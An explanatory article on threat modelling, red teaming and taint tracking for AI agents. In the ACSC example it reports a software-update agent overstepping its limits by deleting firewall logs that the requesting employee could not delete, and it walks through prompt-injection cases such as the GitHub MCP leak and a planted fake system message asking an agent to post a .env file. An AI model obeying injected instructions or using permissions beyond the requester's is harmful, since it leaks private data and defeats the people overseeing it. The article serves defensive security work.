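# Red teaming and threat modelling for AI agents: who owns the work, when it is repeated, and how untrusted data is traced

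## What are red teaming, threat modelling and taint tracking, and why do AI agents need them?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human intervention between steps. People use agents to handle email, write software and sort support tickets. To do this work, an agent reads text that strangers wrote, and it acts with the permissions of the person or organisation it works for. An attacker who can get a few sentences into that text may therefore be able to use those permissions.

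Threat modelling, red teaming and taint tracking are computer security methods that organisations now apply to AI agents. Threat modelling sets out in writing what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and which controls are meant to stop them. Red teaming means making authorised attacks on one's own system to find out how it fails. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and everything derived from it, so that software can stop a risky action that outside text may have influenced. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend threat modelling and red teaming in their joint guidance on agents. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

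### The parts of an agent

An agent has a language model, instructions, tools and usually some form of memory. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send a message on its own. The instructions are the developer's standing text and the user's request. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running code. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Memory is whatever the agent stores from earlier steps or sessions and reads later. An ordinary program passes text between these parts.

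*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how that program works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the user writes again, the program sends the model the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new message.

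Appending tool output to the prompt matters for security because a web page, an email or a bug report that a tool fetches becomes part of the model's next input, alongside the developer's instructions. It normally stays there for every later step of the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, but that version can still contain hostile text from the original. Memory can also carry hostile text from one session to the next.

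### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software has ways to keep commands and data apart. Databases that use SQL, the standard query language, were long vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the text from the form separately from the command, so the database never treats that text as a command.

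A language model has no equivalent place for such a fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a single sequence. Nothing in that process separates an instruction from a quotation. Developers do label parts of the prompt. Codex, for instance, gives each item a role, and text with the system or developer role should outweigh text from the user. But the label only influences the prediction, so the model can still act on a later sentence that reads like an instruction.

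Researchers have tried training models to prioritise real instructions, marking untrusted passages, and running detectors that look for attacks. David C accepts that such techniques can make a successful attack less likely, but doubts that any of them will eliminate the risk. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its access. He therefore advises organisations to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If they cannot tolerate the risk that remains after controls, he says, they should perhaps not use a language model for that job.

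Security people call these attacks prompt injection and distinguish two forms by who writes the text. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user writes the instructions into content that the agent reads. In David C's example, a recruiter makes an ordinary request without seeing that a job applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate.

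NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* treats indirect injection as more serious than direct injection, because a direct injection typically affects only the attacker's own session. That is true as long as the agent has no more permissions than the user. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a case where the agent has more. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

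How much harm an injection can do depends mostly on the tools the agent can use. NVIDIA concluded in its early work on securing agents that if no tool can do anything sensitive, the main risk from a manipulated model is misinformation. This is why agents need more attention than chatbots. After reading a hostile web page, a chatbot may give a wrong answer, but an agent may send the user's files to someone.

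### An example: the triage agent

An agent might triage issues in a public repository, which holds a project's code. An issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. The agent reads each new issue, works out what it concerns and replies with a public comment. It can also read a private repository that belongs to the same organisation.

Anyone with an account can open an issue, and the agent will read it. A stranger's issue text may therefore lead the agent to publish private data in a comment.

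In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The triage agent has all three, and each can have an innocent purpose. It reads strangers' text because that is its job, reads private code to understand the bug, and comments to answer the person who reported it. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on agents in automated software pipelines, finds that those agents have the same combination and can also run commands on the machine that builds the software.

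Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this danger on GitHub, the largest host of code repositories. The researchers planted instructions in an issue in a public repository. Then, acting as the repository's owner, they asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent copied material from the owner's private repositories into a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked details included the owner's salary and a plan to move abroad. Every tool had worked as its makers intended. Invariant Labs place the flaw in the design of the whole agent system, so GitHub could not have removed it by patching its own server. By default, the application asked the user to approve each tool call, but the researchers note that many users switch to permanent approval and stop checking.

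A case from July 2026 is even closer to the triage agent. The firm Noma Security examined a workflow on GitHub's agent product that read newly assigned issues, posted comments in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. InfoQ reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) that an attacker with no credentials could open an issue, wait, and find private content in a public comment. GitHub had put guardrails in place to prevent this, but they failed. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma saw no fix in code and instead proposed a warning in the product's documentation.

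Noma also compares prompt injection to SQL injection. David C calls this comparison dangerous because it raises hopes of a complete fix like the one for databases, but both Noma and David C treat prompt injection as a class of flaw that needs systematic defence.

Both demonstrations were staged, and Invariant Labs sells a scanner for flaws of this kind, so neither shows how often such attacks happen. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in real public repositories whose AI workflows came from several vendors, including text that a person viewing the issue in a browser would not see. This shows that people are attempting these attacks, but not how often they succeed.

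### How the practices fit together

A threat model of the triage agent starts from NVIDIA's two conditions for any such attack: the attacker must be able to get data into the system, and that data must be able to trigger some effect. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an action that could do harm if that data influenced it. Here the issue text is a source, the public comment is a sink, and the model between them can read private code. In a program with a fixed sequence of steps, an engineer could trace every route from source to sink. NVIDIA points out that in a fully autonomous agent the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody can list them all in advance. It is more practical to list the sources and sinks and assume that some route will connect them.

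GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the published security model for its agent workflows, makes the similarly pessimistic assumption that an attacker may take over an untrusted component and make it do anything its privileges permit. For the triage agent, the equivalent is to assume that the model has already followed the stranger's instructions and ask what its tools would then let it do.

Once threat modelling has identified a dangerous path, the organisation can try to close it with a guardrail, which is a control around the model that blocks or filters inputs, outputs or actions, or holds them for approval. A filter might scan issues for suspicious text before the model reads them, or a person might approve each comment. Invariant Labs propose a rule that lets an agent touch only one repository per session, which would stop the triage agent from carrying private code into a public thread.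 The filter only works if it recognises the attack, and David C warns that attackers can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. The one-repository rule doesn't depend on how the attacker words the issue.

Taint tracking gives a guardrail a more reliable signal than the wording of a message. As NVIDIA describes it, the software marks an agent's run as soon as untrusted data enters it, and for the rest of the run either blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again. The triage agent's run would be marked when the agent read the issue. If the agent then read private code and tried to post a comment, the software would block the comment or ask a person to approve it, whether or not anything in the issue looked malicious. The mark has an effect only if a guardrail checks it before each action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies a broader version of the idea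 to a nearly identical agent, with labels for secrecy as well as trust and written policies that decide which actions may proceed.

Red teaming tests whether the path is closed, which the organisation has so far only claimed. A red team could build a copy of the triage agent, place a fake secret in the private repository, file hostile issues and watch the public comments for the secret. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using threat models to define the scenarios for evaluating an agent, and testing its behaviour in an isolated environment before it goes live. Without a threat model, a red team can miss the most important attack because it spends its time on ones that wouldn't harm the organisation.

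The results then go back into the threat model. If the fake secret turns up in a comment, a path that the threat model listed as closed is open. The team can remove the agent's access to the private repository, or add a control and test again. If it does neither, someone with the authority to accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls), usually the system owner, has to do so. Red teams also find paths that nobody had written down, and these go into the threat model too.

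A useful test also has to measure whether the agent still does its work, because a triage agent can avoid leaking anything by refusing every issue. *StepGuard* (2026), which puts a guard model in front of each tool call, therefore reports both task performance and attack success on a benchmark called AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers.

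*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates email, Slack, banking and travel environments in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks while its data contains planted text meant to divert it. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at over 900. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairings in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the targeted attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Fixed code determines each result, mainly by checking the state of the environment (whether the money moved, whether the email went out), because a language model acting as judge could be misled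 by the same injection.

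## How is a threat model of an AI agent made?

A team makes a threat model to work out which attacks matter for its own agent, whereas a benchmark such as AgentDojo comes with its attacks already written. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, guides the work with four questions in its manual *Agentic AI* (2025): what is the team building, what could go wrong, what will the team do about it, and was that enough?

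A team makes a threat model of an AI agent in seven steps. It lists the assets and the agent's permissions, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, lists the sources and sinks, writes out the attack paths, ranks those paths, and assigns a control and a test to each.

### Mapping the agent

Microsoft, in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends starting with assets, the things that need protection, before thinking about attacks. The triage agent's obvious assets are the private code and any passwords or keys developers have left in it. Other assets are the agent's access token, the money the organisation pays for each model call, and readers' trust in comments that carry the organisation's name. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets like trust, although failures there cause the most lasting damage.

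Microsoft also wants teams to write down what the system must never do. For the triage agent, one rule is that private code must never appear in a public comment. A rule this specific is easy to test later.

The list of permissions should come from the access token itself, because the design document may describe a simpler system than the one running. A token issued for one private repository may give access to all of them. A token that can post comments may also be able to edit or close issues.

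The team then diagrams how data moves. Issue text goes into the prompt, the model requests a tool call, private code comes back into the same prompt, and a comment goes out to the public. Microsoft treats the code that assembles the prompt as a separate security boundary, because it combines text from many sources and later steps tend to trust its output.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The triage agent has trust boundaries where a stranger's text enters the prompt, where private code enters the prompt, where the model's output becomes a tool call, and where the comment leaves the organisation. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, point out that these boundaries are fairly fixed in ordinary software. In an agent, the model decides during the run which to cross,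 and the text it is reading can influence that decision.

A threat model's diagram can easily start too late in the process. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) models threats to AP2, Google's protocol for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. AP2 protects an order with digital signatures, so nobody can alter it after signing. But it doesn't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that shape the order beforehand, so an attacker can use them to influence what the agent signs. A diagram that began with the signed order would have missed this attack.

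In the same study, Aviv and colleagues also separate what they assume from what they check. They assume, for example, that the cryptography is sound and that no language model runs the screen on which the user approves a purchase. They then list eight security requirements and look for ways to violate them. Writing assumptions down lets later readers see which ones are no longer true.

Once the map is finished, the team can list sources and sinks. The triage agent's sources include the issue, other people's replies to it, and files that outsiders have contributed to the public repository. Suppliers' descriptions of their tools are also sources, since the agent's program puts them in the prompt too. The main sink is the public comment. Other sinks are the agent's saved notes, if it keeps any, and the paid call to the model, because an attacker can run up the bill.

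### The triage agent's threat table

An attack path joins a source to a sink and describes the harm. Microsoft advises teams to include accidents too. For example, a developer might report a real bug, and the triage agent might quote private code to explain it because that is the most helpful answer.

The table below is a possible threat table for this agent. The scores are illustrative and use the 1-to-5 scales for impact and likelihood that Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*.

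| Attack path | Impact | Likelihood | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue leads the agent to copy private code into a public comment | 5 | 5 | Remove access to the private repository, or allow only one repository per session | Put a fake secret in a test copy's private repository, file hostile issues, and search the comments for the secret |
| A supplier's altered tool sends private code elsewhere | 5 | 2 | Fix the tool's version and review every update | Alter the tool in the test copy and check that the agent's program refuses to load it |
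| The agent quotes private code while answering an honest bug report | 4 | 3 | Remove access to the private repository, or allow only one repository per session | File ordinary issues whose best answer lies in private code, and search the comments |
| A stranger's issue leads the agent to post a malicious link | 3 | 4 | Block links to sites outside an approved list | File issues that ask for such a link and count the comments that contain one |
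| Text from one issue enters the agent's saved notes and changes later replies | 3 | 3 | Delete the notes after each issue | Plant an instruction in one issue, then open a harmless one and read the reply |
| A flood of issues runs up the model bill | 2 | 4 | Limit runs per account and per hour | File several hundred issues and check that the runs stop |

The first path scores 5 for likelihood because people have already demonstrated the attack and it requires no access to the system. Khoo and colleagues give the same reasons for a similar risk.

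Including the accidental leak in the threat model affects the choice of control. A filter that looks for hostile text might stop some attacks on the first path, but it would not stop a leak caused by a bug report written in good faith. Removing the agent's access to the private repository deals with both, and with the altered tool, but will probably make the agent's answers worse.

The order of the rows depends on how the team combines the two scores. Many teams multiply them, which would rank the altered tool (10) below the malicious link (12), even though stolen code is much worse than a bad link. Microsoft argues that multiplication fails for systems used at a very large scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priority by impact alone. Likelihood then determines the kind of response, since frequent failures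 need automatic controls, while people can handle rare ones.

Khoo and colleagues instead have an organisation set minimums for impact and likelihood, and require controls only for risks that reach both. One of their examples sets the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Applied to the triage agent's table, these would require controls only for the leak through a hostile issue and the malicious link. The altered tool would not require controls, despite having the highest possible impact, because its likelihood is below 4.

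Microsoft's argument about scale is weaker for a triage agent that answers fifty issues a day than for a global product. But the altered tool still belongs on the list, because its low likelihood is a guess about what attackers will bother to do, and they can change their minds. Cutting low-impact rows saves work at little risk, but a row with an impact of 5 should stay until someone has a control for it or has explicitly accepted the risk.

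### Why an agent's paths are hard to list

NVIDIA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much the model controls the order of events. At level 0, one request produces one call to one model. At level 1, a request triggers several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model can make choices, such as whether to call a tool, but only at fixed points and never in a loop. At level 3, the model decides freely whether, when and how to use its tools, can revise its plan, and decides when to stop.

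A team could build the triage agent at any of the last three levels. In a level 1 version, the program reads the issue, the model picks a label, and the program posts the prewritten reply for that label. There is one path, and an engineer can confirm that it does not include private code. A level 2 version might let the model make three yes-or-no choices before it replies, such as whether to search the documentation. That gives at most eight paths, few enough to check one by one.

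The agent described so far is at level 3. If it can choose among three tools at every step, there are 3ⁿ possible sequences of n steps, or 59,049 for ten steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The model's choices also depend on what each tool returns, so nobody can predict which sequence a given issue will produce. The threat table stays manageable because the number of source-sink pairs doesn't grow with the number of steps.

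NVIDIA recommends different controls at each level. At level 1, reordering the steps so that untrusted data never reaches a sensitive tool is often enough. At level 2, the team can list the flows, isolate or clean the untrusted data, and ask a person to approve any remaining risk. At level 3, reordering usually no longer works, so NVIDIA recommends cleaning data when the agent retrieves it and following it with taint tracking. Manual approval of every sensitive tool is the last resort.

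In NVIDIA's scheme, a system's level describes how hard it is to predict where untrusted data will go. Most of the potential for harm comes from the tools, so a higher level does not by itself mean a higher risk. NVIDIA counts a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority or changes something physical, such as one that makes a purchase, sends an email or sets a thermostat. A level 3 agent with no sensitive tools can be fairly safe if something checks its output before use, and a level 1 system can safely have a sensitive tool if untrusted text can't reach it.

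By that definition, reading the private repository is sensitive even though it changes nothing, because the agent needs the organisation's authority to do it. A team that looked only at tools that write or delete would miss this risk. Focusing on tools works less well when an agent's words can themselves cause harm. Microsoft includes user safety among the assets, particularly when people may act on a system's guidance, and an agent that gives medical advice could hurt someone without calling any tool.

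### What the main catalogues and frameworks add

A team that starts from nothing will forget things, so several organisations publish aids. OWASP's guide lists 17 threats to agents, each with attack scenarios and suggested controls. It also has six questions that narrow the list: does the agent plan its own steps, rely on stored memory, act through tools, depend on authentication, need people to do its job, or work with other agents? For the triage agent, a "no" to the last question removes three threats that arise only between agents. The question about memory is the most likely to remind a team about the saved notes.

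OWASP deliberately leaves out of the list any threats that also affect ordinary software or simpler uses of language models, because its other guides cover them. A team that used only this list could protect the agent's memory and still leave an ordinary vulnerability in the web server next to it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which complements its broader ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) includes a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which closely matches the triage agent's worst path, where data leaves through a tool that the agent has permission to use. MITRE adapted agent techniques from a catalogue by the security firm Zenity. MITRE (2026) has since reported adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20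 case studies through its Secure AI project.

ATLAS helps most with the likelihood column because it draws on research into real incidents. If a case study describes the same path, a team has a reason beyond intuition for a high score. The catalogue also provides common names for attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a formality.

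ATLAS can also help a team decide where to put a control. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The triage agent's public comment is a similar point because the hostile leak, the accidental leak and the malicious link all pass through it.

MAESTRO divides the system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The layers are the model, the data, the framework that runs the agent, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of users and other agents. Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

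Huang designed MAESTRO to fill gaps in STRIDE, Microsoft's older and widely used method. STRIDE has six categories of threat: impersonation, tampering, denying one's actions, leaking information, disrupting a service and gaining extra privileges. Huang considers it a good starting point but argues that it doesn't cover poisoned training data, unpredictable behaviour or interactions between agents. The triage agent's leak fits STRIDE's category for leaked information, but an engineer wouldn't learn from the category alone that a sentence in a bug report could cause it.

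Working through the layers can also uncover assets that a team has forgotten. Huang lists sensitive data leaking through logs as a threat in the monitoring layer. The table above has no row for the triage agent's logs, which may contain every prompt, including the private code. If outsiders can read the logs, the code is exposed even when the agent never posts a comment.

MAESTRO is still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three groups. It follows the reference architecture in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which puts governance and accountability in their own group.

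### A checklist instead of a threat model?

Foo and Khoo, who work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, write with colleagues that approaches such as MAESTRO, OWASP's guide and NVIDIA's taint tracing are "highly complex, especially for developers untrained in cybersecurity", and that the resulting controls rely heavily on human oversight.

An alternative, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, starts from what an agent can do. A developer ticks the agent's capabilities on a list, such as running code, making business transactions or publishing official communications. The organisation's standard list of risks, called a risk register, then shows the risks that come with each capability. Every entry in the register links a part or capability of the agent to a way of failing, the resulting harm and recommended controls. Some risks apply to every agent because they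 come from its basic parts or design. A central team checks the developers' forms and keeps the register up to date.

One worked example is a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. In the register, 38 risks apply to it. Scoring these and applying the organisation's minimums leaves 10, with 17 associated controls. A second hypothetical agent, which builds web apps for people who can't program, starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because its organisation sets a lower minimum. A developer can follow these steps without drawing a data flow.

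Some people who favour threat modelling support the complaint about complexity. OWASP chose not to follow a formal methodology in its guide because methodologies can deter newcomers. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes that STRIDE takes a lot of time and that teams new to it may feel overwhelmed and miss important things. Leath and Huang's automated scanner, built around MAESTRO, produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, too many for most development teams to know where to begin.

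A capability list can miss the worst risks, which often come from combinations of capabilities, such as the triage agent's lethal trifecta. Khoo and colleagues name risks from interacting capabilities as a common kind of residual risk, so someone has to look for them after the checklist is complete.

A developer can also tick the wrong boxes. ARC's draft register lists prompt injection through malicious websites under internet access. The triage agent does not browse the web, so a developer could reasonably leave that box empty, even though hostile text can arrive in any issue. The developer might still catch the problem through a more general entry about unsanitised input in the agent's instructions, if they realise that it applies.

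Matching risks to capabilities can easily go wrong, as the paper's own example shows. In the draft register, three of the research agent's ten remaining risks fall under tool use, computer use and other programmatic interfaces, but the agent's list of capabilities includes none of these. This may only be a numbering error, but a busy developer could make a similar mistake. The register also lags somewhat behind attackers, because Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support.

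A checklist still works well for deciding which agents need a full threat model. Most organisations can't draw data flows for every small assistant their staff set up, and ARC is already meant to give riskier systems more scrutiny. The form could also ask whether the agent can read text from outsiders, read private data and send anything out, as the triage agent can. If it can do all three, someone with security training should draw its data flows.

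### Do these methods find real flaws?

No published experiment appears to have given teams an agent with known flaws and counted how many they found with each method. Khoo and colleagues state that neither ARC nor one rival framework has had an empirical evaluation yet, and they describe OWASP's guide as drawing on practitioners' examples without a formal evaluation.

The study of Google's payment protocol is the most thorough attempt to check a threat model against a working system. Using MAESTRO, Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a testbed and carried out five attacks, which showed that all eight threats were technically possible. But the same researchers wrote the threat model, built the target and attacked it, and successful attacks on listed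 threats can't show how many the list missed. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) also used MAESTRO on a system they had built, a prototype agent for network monitoring.

Leath and Huang ran their scanner on a representative agent with five tools. In about three seconds it mapped 24 assets and 169 data flows and reported nine threats. It also traced a route from a user's message, through the model, to shell commands and the database, with no permission check on the way. This is a serious design flaw, and it is useful to find it automatically. However, Leath and Huang built both the scanner and the framework, and they don't report how often the scanner raises false alarms or misses flaws. They also report that every agent with tool access they scanned had critical findings, so a critical finding does little to show which agents are more dangerous.

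*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three methods on one smaller company's system. The researchers checked how much of OWASP's top ten risks for language models each method covered, and asked seven of the company's developers whether each had helped to identify important threats. Neither check tested whether an attacker could have carried out the threats that the methods identified. The developers' opinions still matter for adoption, since a team will abandon a method it dislikes.

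Research on ordinary software has gone further by measuring precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of actual threats that people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes one controlled experiment that found no statistically significant difference between two versions of STRIDE in precision, recall or how quickly people worked. If that also holds for agents, a team loses little by choosing the method its developers will finish.

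## How does taint tracking follow untrusted data through an agent?

Taint tracking software labels data as it enters an agent, carries the label wherever the data goes, and checks the label when the agent tries to act. It therefore does not need a list of the routes between the agent's sources and sinks.

The idea is much older than language models. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning proposed giving all data a security class and ranking the classes, so that information could move to a more restricted class but never to a less restricted one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, uses her paper as one of the starting points for its literature search.

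Dynamic taint analysis applies a similar rule while a program runs. Suppose a stranger types x into a web form and the program combines it with its own value y to make z. Because x is marked as untrusted, the tracker marks z too and can later stop it from entering a database command. TaintDroid, a research system for Android phones, used this technique to detect private data leaving the phone.

In an ordinary program, a value can be traced back to the values it was computed from. A language model's reply can't be traced this way, because any part of the prompt may have influenced it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore treat everything in the prompt as an input to everything the model writes, so one untrusted sentence makes the whole reply untrusted. They mention a less strict method, which looks for the messages that influenced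 a reply and generates it again from those alone, but they leave it out of their system for simplicity.

### Labels and how they combine

Every item of data carries two labels. The integrity label is untrusted if an outsider could have written or changed the item, and trusted otherwise. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the item. A public web page would be untrusted and readable by everyone, while a payroll file might be trusted and readable only by the payroll staff. Simpler systems replace the set of readers with two values, public and private.

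To combine labels, the software needs them ranked by how restrictive they are. Untrusted ranks above trusted, because an agent may do less with untrusted data. A set of readers ranks above any larger set that contains it. Labels ordered this way form a lattice, so any two have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

A derived item takes the least upper bound of the labels of everything that went into it. For two inputs with integrity labels i₁ and i₂ and reader sets R₁ and R₂, the rule is:

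(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least upper bound. The result is trusted only if both inputs are trusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

The software applies this rule throughout a run. It keeps a context label for the conversation so far and combines it with the label of each new message. The model's reply takes the context label. A tool's result combines the labels of the request, its arguments and the data the tool read. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public, the least restrictive label. Under this rule, the context label can then only stay the same or become more restrictive.

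Before each tool call, a policy engine (ordinary code, separate from the model) compares the labels with written rules. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Consequential actions:** the agent may take the action only if the request and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is among the data's permitted readers.

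Under the confidentiality rule alone, a prompt injection in a hostile email could still make the agent send a message, but only to people already allowed to read its contents. The rule for consequential actions stops the hostile email from causing the message, but it lets the agent disclose private data when the whole context is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure. An organisation that wants both protections can require both rules.

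Microsoft calls this approach deterministic because the same labels and policy always produce the same decision, however an attacker words the text. The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on, but not what an observer might infer from the order of its tool calls.

### The triage agent, label by label

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses an agent very similar to the triage agent as its example. A stranger files an issue about a failed build on a Mac. The issue ends with a fake system message that tells the agent to read `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, and post its contents as a reply.

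Suppose the policy is that a public comment may contain only public data. The labels then change as follows.

| Step | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts with the developer's instructions | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the public issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
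| The agent tries to post a public comment | Untrusted, private | The software refuses the call |

The private file is trusted because the organisation's own staff wrote it. But combining it with the issue gives a context labelled both untrusted and private, although neither item had both labels alone. These are two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and the public comment would add the third.

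The software lets the agent read the file, even though the hostile text may have prompted it to, because reading sends nothing to the attacker. It refuses the next step, which is posting a public comment. The result is the same if the software tracks who may read each piece of data. Everyone may read the issue but only staff may read the file, so only staff may read anything derived from both, and a public comment would show it to everyone.

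If the agent had answered from public code alone, the context would have stayed labelled public and the comment would have gone out without approval. The policy also catches the accidental leak listed in the threat table, because a bug report written in good faith produces the same labels as a malicious one.

This rule does not catch the malicious link, because the issue and the link are both public and the agent may therefore post the link. The organisation could require a trusted context for every comment, but then the agent could never answer a stranger's issue. Keeping the approved list of sites from the threat table is better. Microsoft's example uses the stricter rule for tools that change files. Once the agent has read an untrusted issue, it may not write to the repository, so a stranger cannot use it to alter the build settings.

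Microsoft's email example involves no attacker at all. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

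The software in this example treats each email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Costa and colleagues do the same, but point out that someone may have shared an email more widely than its address lines show. The label can also be stricter than anyone intended. By the same calculation, the agent could not send Priya a thank-you note after reading Marco's email, even if the note contained nothing from Marco.

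### FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main context

With a basic tracker, one untrusted message restricts the agent for the rest of the run. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, delays the restriction by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

It builds on the two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can then use that name to have the software show the summary to the user, without receiving the summary itself.

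FIDES uses such names only for data that would make the context label more restrictive. Its planner, the code that decides what goes into the main model's prompt and what happens to the reply, checks every tool result for such data. It stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The rest of the result goes into the prompt as usual. When the model uses the name in a later tool call, the planner fills in the contents, which keep their own label.

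In the simplest of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague on Slack. The main model requests the emails, receives a variable name, and puts that name in the message. Any hostile instructions in the emails are forwarded inside the variable, where they can't influence the main model's choice of tool or recipient.

If the user wants a summary of the emails, the main model calls the quarantined model to write it, because the main model can't read the emails itself. The summary goes into another untrusted variable. A hostile email might still make the summary misleading or empty. But the policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body, so the email cannot redirect the summary to an attacker.

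A harder request is to check the emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one. Here the main model needs information from the untrusted text before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to true or false. The software enforces this restriction as the model generates the answer, so the answer can't contain instructions. The planner then reveals the answer to the main model. If there is an invitation, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable for the calendar tool.

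Costa and colleagues add an answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three (log₂ 8 = 3). The triage agent could use this to sort issues into eight categories. A hostile issue might end up in the wrong category, but it couldn't pass the main model an instruction to read a password file.

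This limits an attacker's influence without removing it. In the calendar example, a hostile email could still cause a false appointment with details the attacker chose. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tool can do, so the same one-bit answer might be acceptable for a calendar but not for a bank transfer.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging over five runs. They compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the prompt. They assumed that the attacker knew the names of the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either.

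So the policy checks provided the security in this test, even for the basic agent. Hiding text in variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
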